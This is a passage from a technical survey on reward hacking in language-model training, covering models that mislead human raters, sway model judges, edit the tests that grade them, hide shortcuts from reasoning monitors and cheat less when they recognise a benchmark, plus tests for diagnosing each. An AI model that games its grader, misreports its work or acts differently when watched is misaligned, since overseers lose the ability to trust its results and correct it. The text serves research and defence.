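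Manipulation also makes evaluators' errors correlated. Suppose nine evaluators err independently on ordinary wrong answers, each accepting 5% of them. Training then makes half of the policy's wrong answers deceptive, and each evaluator accepts those 90% of the time. If $\bar a$ is the average acceptance rate, the correlation between two evaluators' errors is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(a)}{\bar a(1-\bar a)}=\frac{0.181}{0.249}=0.72.$$

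With that correlation, the nine evaluators count as only 1.3 independent ones. Their errors are correlated because they all read the same answers, even though none of the evaluators has changed and they don't influence one another.

### Human raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training makes models better at convincing people of wrong answers. It used two tasks with known solutions. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the second, a coding model of the same size attempted programming problems.

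The rewards were not designed to encourage deception. For the questions, one reward model was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and another on preferences from ChatbotArena, a website where users compare models' answers. For the programs, the policy was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests per program.

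The researchers then paid 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs. The raters had three minutes per question or ten minutes per program and didn't know whether an output came from before or after training. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but the raters' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. The table covers problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

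| Source of the training reward | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after | Raters who became less accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 71% |
| ChatbotArena preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 76% |
| Two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 90% |

Carelessness doesn't explain the increase. People judging the questions used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests. The trained models produced more consistent arguments for wrong answers, with more convincing evidence, some of it invented. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the raters' tests, which were not used in training.

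When Wen and colleagues trained on the true reward instead, accuracy improved and the models misled raters far less often. The models therefore learned to mislead raters because of the gap between the proxy and the true reward, not because of reinforcement learning itself.

Adding raters would have helped before training but done harm afterward. With the first reward in the table, a single rater approved 41% of the wrong answers before training and 65% after. If all the wrong answers were equally convincing, a majority of five independent raters would have approved about 33% before training and 77% after. More time or expertise might have helped more than extra votes, but Wen and colleagues did not vary either.

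### Users whom a policy can single out

A policy that knows something about its evaluator can adapt its manipulation to that person. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one scenario, the model learned to claim it had booked a ticket when the booking had failed and the user couldn't see the failure. In another, users described a harmful habit, and the model learned to encourage the users who rewarded encouragement.

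These behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training, even though the model had already undergone safety training. They also appeared in Gemma models with up to 27 billion parameters. When only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from their background information and behaved well with everyone else.

Each user rates only her own conversations, so misleading ratings are the norm in a susceptible user's conversations. A developer who averaged the ratings of all users would miss this and treat that 2% as a small amount of noise.

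Having randomly chosen people rate the conversations should help against this kind of targeting, since 98% of them would not share the susceptibility. Williams and colleagues argue that a policy usually has no information about which paid annotator will rate it, so it can learn only manipulation that works on annotators in general. Random assignment would not protect against that kind of manipulation, and they did not test random assignment.

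They did test two other remedies. One mixed standard safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total, and barely reduced the harmful behavior. The other used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations it judged harmful. This often helped, but in some scenarios the model still learned harmful behavior from the borderline conversations that remained. In the booking scenario, the filter stopped the false claims of success, but the model switched to a subtler way of avoiding bad ratings.

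The users in these experiments were simulated, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the users' reactions were unrealistic. The shift to a different behavior has since appeared in programming too. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained coding models with a flawed set of tests. When they closed some of the loopholes, the models switched to others that still earned a reward.

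### Model judges

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used language models as evaluators in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their reference judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned in writing first. Finally, the researchers trained policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against the smaller judges and had the reference judge score the results.

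Every policy trained against a judge that didn't reason learned to hack the reward. Its score from the training judge approached the maximum while its score from the reference judge fell. Larger training judges delayed this fall and raised the peak reference score, but a KL penalty didn't prevent the fall. Policies trained against judges that had learned from the reference judge's reasoning kept improving their reference scores.

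In the table, agreement refers to answers from before policy training, and 100 means perfect agreement.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with the reference judge | Reference judge's score for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell after a peak |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a written rubric | 89.7 | Fell after a peak |
| 8B, reasoning learned without the reference's examples | 86.0 | Fell after a peak |
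| 4B, reasoning learned from the reference | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the reference | 89.3 | Kept rising |

A judge's agreement with the reference on a fixed set of answers did not predict whether it would resist hacking during training. The rubric-guided judge had the highest agreement, but training with it still led to hacking. Training with the judge that had the lowest agreement produced policies that the reference scored highly.

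The high scores were also misleading. When the researchers read about 100 outputs from a Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge, they found that it had learned to consistently produce text that swayed the judge instead of doing what the user asked. Gains had been slow for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then accelerated, probably because the policy had learned this strategy. The researchers rewrote the reference judge's instructions several times to warn against the pattern, but the judge still gave such outputs high scores.

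The manipulation also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had played no part in training. GPT-4.1 compares pairs of answers in the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, and on the creative-writing part the policy beat the baseline 89.6% of the time. Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2%. On the benchmark's harder prompts, the policy scored 39.1%, but another policy, trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 86.2%.

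This is strong evidence that one output can mislead several judges, but the judges were less independent than they may appear. The small judge had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, and OpenAI developed both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. The policies that started from Qwen models also didn't do as well on the benchmark. A judge from another developer might not have been misled. However, Rentschler and Roberts trained a policy against four evaluators from different model families, and it eventually learned patterns that most of them rewarded.

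### The scoring process

A policy can also act on the scoring process, for example by changing the test that grades its work. *Countdown-Code* studies this with an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both the solution and the test, so it can earn the reward without solving the puzzle. A separate program computes the true reward, which training doesn't use.

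Two of eight models learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone. The other six improved at the puzzle, though they had the same loophole. The researchers then fine-tuned the resistant models on examples written by OpenAI's o4-mini, which had occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a solution. They kept the 15,599 examples that passed the test, about 1.2% of which were hacks.

After this step, two Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion parameters began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Their hacking rates reached 80% to 90% during training and over 96% in the final evaluation, and their true reward collapsed. Llama-3.1-8B was given the same examples and hardly hacked, so the effect of a small share of bad examples depends on the model.

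To check that the share of hacks mattered, the researchers made training sets of 2,000 examples containing 5%, 10% or 20% hacks. Higher shares led to earlier hacking in all three small models tested. In Qwen2.5-3B, hacking leveled off near 19% when 5% of the examples were hacks, and at roughly 45% to 52% when 10% or 20% were.

The behavior also spread to ordinary programming tasks. On the HumanEval benchmark, the share of apparently successful programs that exploited the visible tests rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B. A language model classified the programs, and its labels showed moderate to substantial agreement with human labels. The exploits differed in kind from those in the puzzle, which suggests that the models had learned a general tendency rather than one trick.

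The researchers tried several remedies on the most susceptible model. A penalty reduced the reward for a detected hack from 1 to $1-p$, with $p$ between 0.25 and 0.75. If an honest attempt succeeds with probability $s$, hacking still earns more on average whenever

$$1-p>s.$$

A penalty of 0.25 therefore favors honest work only once the model solves more than 75% of the puzzles, while a penalty of 0.75 favors it above 25%. Larger penalties worked better, but even the smallest brought hacking below 20%, and the true reward kept improving. The largest penalty also cut the hacking rate on HumanEval from 38% to 15%. Warnings in the prompt suppressed hacking faster, but the stricter warning reduced the true reward to zero.

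Removing the hacks before fine-tuning kept hacking near zero and gave the highest true reward, about 0.78. This required checking for hacks only once, while the penalty required a detector throughout training. A simple comparison of files revealed every hack in this puzzle, so the experiment does not show how a penalty works when some hacks escape detection.

Stopping a model from hacking may not remove the ability behind it. Beigi and colleagues asked a 14-billion-parameter coding model, at different stages of training, whether given programs were correct and whether the tests would accept them. The model became better at predicting what the tests would accept before it began to hack often. Switching to a correct reward suppressed hacking, but the ability remained, and hacking soon returned when the researchers restored the flawed tests. A low hacking rate at one point in training is therefore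 weak evidence of how often the model will hack later.

### How often current agents cheat

The best current models seldom cheat in tests, but others often do. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The tracker lists Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0%. InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) adds 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

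These figures cover more than evaluator manipulation. Faisal explains that Gray Swan also counts cases where an agent crosses a boundary or reaches a goal in a way that undermines it. One agent, asked to free up disk space, deleted a large file that another team was using. This was a serious failure, but the agent didn't necessarily deceive anyone.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found cheating in its cybersecurity tests. According to 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, the rates in July ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI used a language model to find the cases and treats the rates as lower bounds because the model can miss some. AISI's rates aren't comparable with Gray Swan's because their tests use different tasks and definitions.

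Even a rate near 1% can matter if developers train another model on the outputs, as the examples from o4-mini showed. None of these tests measures what would happen if further training rewarded the cheating.

### Noise fixes against manipulation

Only some of the conclusions about noise fixes come from experiments that included manipulation. The rest are inferred from how the fix works or from error rates measured for another purpose.

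| Fix | Effect on manipulation | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More raters | Helps while most raters see through it, then makes it worse | Argued from Wen and colleagues' error rates |
| Ensemble of model judges | Did not prevent it | Tested by Rentschler and Roberts with four evaluators |
| Pessimism | Helps if an informed evaluator objects, but increases the reward for fooling everyone | Argued |
| Dropping labels that disagree with the rest | Makes it worse if the informed raters are a minority | Argued |
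| Filtering by the proxy reward | Keeps the successful manipulation | Tested in *Countdown-Code* |
| Filtering by another model | Helps in some cases and shifts the behavior in others | Tested by Williams and colleagues |
| Correcting for a known error rate | Fails as the policy changes the rate | Argued |

Pessimism has two opposite effects. Suppose a share $a$ of the evaluators accepts a response, each giving 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. Subtracting one standard deviation from the mean score gives

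$$a-\sqrt{a(1-a)}.$$

A response that convinces half of the evaluators scores 0 instead of 0.5, so the policy gains nothing by deceiving only half of them. But convincing all of the evaluators instead of nine-tenths raises the score from 0.6 to 1, whereas the plain mean would rise only from 0.9 to 1. An honest answer that one evaluator in ten misunderstands therefore scores 0.6, while a deception that nobody catches scores 1.

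Whether relabeling works also depends on where its information comes from. In *Countdown-Code*, filtering a dataset by the proxy reward couldn't remove any successful hacks, because a successful hack passes the proxy's test by definition. Filtering the same dataset by the true reward removed them all, because the cheating had not affected that reward.

### A formal limit, and a way around it

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved that this need for outside information is general. In their model, an agent moves between states, and the reward it observes in each state may differ from the true reward. For example, a household robot might discover that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum observed reward.

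Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that any pattern of corruption is possible. Then every world with true reward $R$ has a mirror world with true reward $1-R$, where corruption makes the observed rewards the same as in the first world. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both. If it earns a true total of $G$ over $t$ steps in the first world, it earns $t-G$ in the mirror world.

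Let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest totals possible in the first world. The highest possible total in the mirror world is then $t-m$. Compared with the best policy in each world, the agent's two losses add up to

$$(M-G)+\big((t-m)-(t-G)\big)=M-m.$$

In at least one of the worlds, its loss is therefore at least $(M-m)/2$, half the largest possible loss. Averaging or discounting the observed rewards cannot change this, because both worlds produce the same observations.

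Knowing that corruption is rare may not help either. Everitt and colleagues construct environments with many good states and at most two corrupt ones. An agent that maximizes the observed reward can still end up choosing a corrupt state forever, and so can a Bayesian agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one. With 100 states that might be corrupt, the worst-case loss approaches 0.99 per step out of a maximum of 1, even though only 2% of the states are corrupt.

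The agent can avoid this problem by learning about a state's reward while in a different state, which Everitt and colleagues call decoupled feedback. For example, a report about the shower that reaches the robot in the kitchen doesn't pass through the short-circuited sensor. Suppose corruption depends only on where the agent is when it receives a report, and at most $q$ states corrupt the reports. The agent can then learn a state's true reward if it can observe that state either from one state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ states. In the second case, at most $q$ reports are wrong and at least $q+1$ are right, so the majority is correct.

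This explains when more raters can help against manipulation. In the theorem, the majority is reliable because a corrupt state distorts only the reports received in that state. A false claim in a summary reaches everyone who reads it, but readers who can open the document also have information that the policy didn't write. The theorem doesn't apply to a bias that all raters share, and Everitt and colleagues note that even decoupled feedback cannot distinguish honest reports from reports that are all wrong in the same way.

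A modest amount of outside information can be enough, as it was when Rentschler and Roberts gave their evaluator a few true answers. Gupta and Joshi describe similar results for policies that grade themselves by majority vote. When a formal proof checker had to confirm the majority's answer, the average score was 35.4, compared with 35.6 for training with correct answers. In another study, using correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented a collapse when the researchers chose those problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

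Developers can also make the scoring process harder for the policy to reach. In one set of tests that Gupta and Joshi surveyed, securing the graders of tool-using agents cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing task success. These agents were not training against the secured graders, so the result doesn't show whether a policy that was would eventually find other exploits.

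## How a fix can hide an error, and tests that reveal it

Developers can rarely measure the true reward, so they judge a fix by indirect signs, such as whether evaluators agree, how closely the proxy matches a second measurement, or whether the model's written reasoning mentions a shortcut. A fix hides an error when it removes the sign but not the error. For instance, an ensemble shows little disagreement about lists if every member rewards them. In the selection model, removing noise narrowed the gap between proxy and true reward even as the loss grew. In the arithmetic experiments, alternating with a correct checker restored accuracy, but the trigger that fooled the broken checker remained.

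### A penalty on written reasoning

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a case of accidental masking. In a small training run, separate from any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures.

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
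| Features of solutions that go with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

A monitor that searched the reasoning for mentions of shortcuts would have shown a large improvement, even though the solutions suggest that hacking became more common.

If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, every 100 hacks at the start (11 silent and 89 mentioned) would have become 126 by the end (46 silent and 80 mentioned). Silent hacks would then have quadrupled, while mentioned ones would have fallen by only about 10%. The much larger drop in hacking words may mean that the model also wrote less about the hacks it still mentioned.

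In a comparable run that computed the penalty without access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in mentions. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the extra hacking, which reinforcement learning can produce without a penalty. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the run as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini models control the content of their reasoning better than OpenAI's models do, so the effect might be weaker elsewhere.

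### Why agreement between judges proves little

Agreement is the sign that developers of ensembles and judge panels rely on most. Afrin and Shihab prove that it can't rule out an error that all the judges share. They write judge $j$'s score for a response $a$ to a given prompt as

$$R_j(a)=q(a)+b_j+e_j(a),$$

where $q$ is the true quality, $b_j$ is a constant for that judge and prompt, and $e_j$ is the judge's error on the particular response. Each judge's errors average zero over the candidate responses, because $b_j$ absorbs any constant part.

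Now take any function $h(a)$ that also averages zero over the candidates. Add it to the true quality and subtract it from every judge's error:

$$q'(a)=q(a)+h(a),\qquad e'_j(a)=e_j(a)-h(a).$$

The new quality and errors add up to the same scores, since $h$ cancels, so the differences between judges are also the same. But the panel's mean error changes from $\bar e$ to $\bar e-h$. The scores fit both descriptions equally well, so no calculation that uses only the scores can determine the shared error.

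In the next table, three judges score a short summary, A, and a long one, B. Two different sets of facts produce the same scores.

| | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from the three judges | −0.6, −0.5, −0.4 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 |
| Case 1: true quality | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Case 1: errors | −0.1, 0, 0.1 | 0.1, 0, −0.1 |
| Case 2: true quality | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Case 2: errors | −1.1, −1.0, −0.9 | 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 |

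In case 1, B is better and the judges make small, separate errors. In case 2, A is better, but all three judges overrate B by about two points relative to A. The panel picks B with the same level of agreement in both cases. The mirror worlds in Everitt and colleagues' proof about corrupted rewards work similarly.

Disagreement does measure something, namely the part of the error that differs between judges. Suppose all $J$ judges have the same constant $b_j$ and the same error variance $s^2$, and their errors have an average correlation of $r$. The average squared distance of the judges' scores from the panel's mean is then

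$$\frac{J-1}{J}\,s^2(1-r).$$

Disagreement and the variance of an ensemble's mean error add up to exactly $s^2$. So if individual judges stay equally inaccurate, any fall in disagreement comes with an equal rise in the variance of the mean error. For example, suppose training moves a policy toward answers that mislead five judges in the same way, so that $r$ rises from 0.1 to 0.8. Disagreement falls from $0.72s^2$ to $0.16s^2$, while the variance of the mean error triples from $0.28s^2$ to $0.84s^2$. A developer who treats disagreement as a measure of uncertainty would conclude that the reward had become more reliable.

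### Two independent measures of quality

Finding the shared error takes information from outside the panel, or a strong assumption about the form of the error. A single outside measure is not enough if it is noisy, because its own noise looks like an error common to all the judges. Afrin and Shihab therefore use two measures, $q+\eta_1$ and $q+\eta_2$, where $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are their errors. Subtracting each measure from the panel's mean score leaves $\bar e-\eta_1$ and $\bar e-\eta_2$, apart from constants. The covariance of these two differences is

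$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)-\mathrm{Cov}(\bar e,\eta_1)-\mathrm{Cov}(\bar e,\eta_2)+\mathrm{Cov}(\eta_1,\eta_2).$$

If the three errors are unrelated, the last three terms are zero and only the variance of the panel's mean error remains. In a simulation where that variance was 0.625, a single measure with a noise variance of 1 gave an estimate of 1.626, while two such measures gave 0.623.

The formula also shows how the method fails when errors are related. Suppose the only possible error is a length bias with a variance of 1.

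| Who has the length bias | True variance of the panel's error | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Judges only | 1 | 1 |
| Judges and one measure | 1 | 0 |
| Judges and both measures | 1 | 0 |
| Both measures, but not the judges | 0 | 1 |

In the second row, one biased measure hides the whole bias, even though the other measure is perfect. A developer who combined human ratings with an exact checker would get this result if the raters shared the judges' preference for length.

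Afrin and Shihab consider the method most credible when the two measures work by different mechanisms, such as an exact checker and a separate judge. They also compared two reward models built on different companies' language models. The models' rankings correlated at 0.42 on school mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Two measures of the same quality with unrelated errors should not be negatively correlated, so at least one of these assumptions fails on the open-ended prompts.

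The method also needs a lot of data to give a guarantee. On school mathematics, where exact answers served as one of the measures, the estimated error variance was typically about 0.017. With 80 pairs of answers, the allowance for sampling error was 0.61, which made the bound useless. Shrinking that allowance to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

### A better judge for an incomplete rubric

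Changing one part of an evaluation at a time can locate an error without estimating its variance. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) does this for rewards based on rubrics. Each prompt has its own rubric, a list of weighted criteria that an answer should meet, such as naming at least three symptoms. A language-model judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

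They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was gpt-oss-120b. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, whose scores were not used in training, scored the same answers with the same rubrics. Any difference between the panel's scores and the training judge's must therefore come from the judges, not the rubrics.

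Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous check. They counted a new credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Wrong new credits, medical | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
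| Wrong new credits, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The trend in wrong new credits is more informative than the level, because a judge that errs at random also gives some. The strong judge's steady 15–21% may therefore be mostly ordinary error. The increase under the weak judge points to exploitation, though the share of wrong credits could also rise because the policy has fewer real improvements left to make. Other measurements support the exploitation explanation. In the medical run, the panel's score for the policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then fell to 0.36, while the weak judge's score kept rising. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy lost a quarter of its earlier gain. Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar increase in wrong credits.

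The researchers also sorted 53,447 wrongly awarded credits by type. In 36% of them, the judge had accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 35% it had credited something the answer didn't state, and in 29% it had accepted too loose a match. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same.

The second comparison used the same panel without the rubric. With the rubric, the judges preferred the policy trained with the strong medical judge to the starting model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the starting model on 78.4%. The table gives the average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

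| Quality | Starting model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

A likely reason is that the rubrics mostly rewarded adding content. Criteria that require something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria against errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share it met of those against errors or unwanted content fell slightly. Its answers nearly tripled in length and contained more false claims. These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test the explanation by training with rebalanced rubrics.

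The stronger judge reduced the decline in overall quality, as rated by one judge without the rubric, from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But it also removed most of the visible disagreement between the training reward and the panel, so a developer who compared only those two could conclude that the reward was now sound.

The result without the rubric depends partly on the judges' instructions to mark down padding and count false claims, so the comparison replaced one set of criteria with another. The panel may also make some of the same mistakes as the training judges, although its members agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another. Each setting had only one training run.

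Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no panel. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample answers, and measure how much less likely the policy would be to write those answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns what the rubric requires. Across all four runs, the measure's correlation with the panel's score was 0.91 to 0.97, and it reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's best score. A developer could use it to decide when to stop training against a weak judge. But it compares the policy with answers written to satisfy the rubric, so it can't reveal what the rubric leaves out.

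### Four tests for the source of an error

When quality falls while the score rises, any of the three causes may be responsible. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, similarly argues that a symptom alone does not identify which variant of Goodhart's law is at work, and that each diagnosis needs evidence of its own mechanism. Four tests can provide such evidence.

| Test | Noise | Bias | Manipulation |
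|---|---|---|---|
| Add independent data | Error shrinks | Error remains | Error remains, and may grow as training continues |
| Vary one feature and keep the content fixed | No consistent change | Score follows the feature | Often no change, because the false claim is part of the content |
| Score again with a different evaluator | Score falls just as much when the same kind of evaluator rates again | Score falls further if the new evaluator lacks the bias | Score falls further if the new evaluator knows the facts |
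| Change the policy's access to the evaluator | No change | Evaluator's preference remains | Advantage shrinks or behavior changes |

As in any comparison of fixes, developers need to keep the amount of optimization the same throughout.

### Adding independent data

If a developer has a trusted sample of true rewards, she can measure a reward model's average squared error at two sizes of training set. Suppose the error consists of a fixed part $B^2$ from bias and a part $V/n$ from noise, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. If $M_n$ is the error with $n$ comparisons and $M_{4n}$ the error with four times as many, then

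$$B^2=\frac{4M_{4n}-M_n}{3}.$$

An error that falls from 0.30 to 0.15 thus leaves 0.10 that more data of the same kind would not remove.

The test underestimates bias if the trusted sample comes from raters with the same tastes, because their shared preference then counts as truth. It overestimates bias if the new data are not independent. In their audit, Afrin and Shihab found that four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, so averaging lowered the error variance by a third instead of the three quarters expected from four independent judges. Even if all of that error were chance error in the judges' common training data, the formula would attribute 56% of it to bias. Collecting new comparisons from new raters avoids this problem better than training more models on the old comparisons. The responses should also come from the current policy, because it may have learned exploits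 that were rare in earlier samples.

### Varying one feature

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, turn the second test into a procedure. They make five versions of an answer that change only the format, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headers, and keep its length within 5%. Another five versions change the content and keep the format. Let $\Delta_f$ be the average score lost when the format changes and $\Delta_c$ the average lost when the content changes. The test flags an answer if

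$$G=\frac{\Delta_f}{\Delta_f+\Delta_c}$$

exceeds a threshold, because the score then depends mainly on format. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator.)

In one of their examples, a judge gave a repetitive answer full of headings 8.2 out of 10, while people gave it 5.1. Changing its format lowered the judge's score by 0.31, while changing its content raised it by 0.12. A clear summary got 8.1 from the judge and 7.9 from people, and its judge score fell by 0.08 when its format changed and by 0.15 when its content changed. The summary has $G=0.35$, but the repetitive answer has $G=1.63$, although $G$ is supposed to lie between 0 and 1. When $\Delta_c$ is negative, $G$ can also be negative for an answer that benefits from its format, so it is safer to look at the two changes separately.

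On 1,200 examples labeled by people, 74.2% of the answers flagged by the full detection system were actual cases of gaming the judge, and the system found 78.6% of all such cases. Its warnings came a median of three checkpoints before people noticed a decline in quality. The same idea worked in simulated environments, where the researchers slightly changed the physics to see whether a high reward depended on a bug.

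The test's usefulness depends on how common gaming is. About 17% of the labeled answers gamed the judge. If only 1% had, nearly nine in ten flags would be false alarms, given the same detection rate and the reported false-positive rate of 6.2%. A rewrite can also change the meaning by accident. Akter and colleagues check for this with automatic similarity measures, and the false-positive rate rose to 18.3% when rewrites failed the check. Against deliberate attempts to evade the test, the share of correct flags fell to 65.9%.

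Even a perfect rewrite shows only that the evaluator responds to a feature. Whether that response is an error depends on what people want, and Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people favored lists about as much as reward models did. Human raters should therefore judge the same rewrites.

The test also covers only the features that someone thought to vary. *IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) can help choose them. It compares a trained policy's answers with the starting policy's and fits a reward that explains the difference. It then splits this reward into features and flags those that are unusually active in known examples of hacking. It identified hacking features with over 90% precision, but it needs those examples to start with.

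A manipulative summary can easily pass this test. If it scores well because of a false claim, changing its format leaves the score high and changing its content lowers the score, just as with an honest summary.

### Scoring with a different kind of evaluator

A lower score from a second evaluator does not by itself show that the first was biased, because the response with the highest score usually got a lucky rating. In the selection model with a noise variance of 4, the average score of the best of 100 responses would fall from 6.14 to 2.05 on a fresh rating of the same kind, and to about 1.02 with an evaluator that lacks the bias. The drop from 6.14 to 2.05 is due to noise, and the further drop to 1.02 is due to bias. Developers should therefore use both kinds of second rating.

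To look for manipulation, they can give the same kind of evaluator the facts, such as access to the document behind a claim.

Agreement from a second evaluator is weaker evidence, because both evaluators may make the same mistake. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, outputs that swayed the training judge also swayed GPT-4.1. A program that checks the result, or a person with access to the facts, is a more independent test than another language model. Disagreement can also mislead, because an evaluator built differently may measure a different quality. For example, judges without a rubric may give brevity more weight than the rubric's designers do.

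### Changing the policy's access to the evaluator

The last test separates manipulation from bias. For example, developers can train two copies of a policy from the same checkpoint and let only one edit the tests that grade it. If hacking appears only in that copy, the hacking depends on being able to edit the tests. A judge's bias toward long answers would affect both copies. Google's comparison run applied the same logic by hiding the reasoning from the evaluator.

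Developers can also change the policy's beliefs. OpenAI and Apollo Research did this with invented documents in the experiments that found o3 siding with its grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on the open model Olmo 3 in December and did not reproduce the effect. This suggests that ordinary training with a checker doesn't always produce such behavior, although the documents may also have failed to change Olmo's beliefs about its grader.

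Removing access too late can give a false negative. A policy that has already learned the behavior may keep it after access is removed, as the surviving triggers in the arithmetic experiments suggest. The two copies should therefore start from a checkpoint saved before the behavior appeared.

A capable model may also recognize the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task's prompt to tell the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a single environment designed to tempt models, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. If the effect is general, a low cheating rate in a test the model can recognize is weak evidence of how often it cheats elsewhere.

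The same post describes how a model's explanation of its work can mislead a person who is checking it. Several of the grader's cheating flags looked like mistakes at first, because Fable 5.2's explanations seemed honest. Closer inspection showed that the numbers in the code differed from those in the explanations, and the difference changed what the solutions did.
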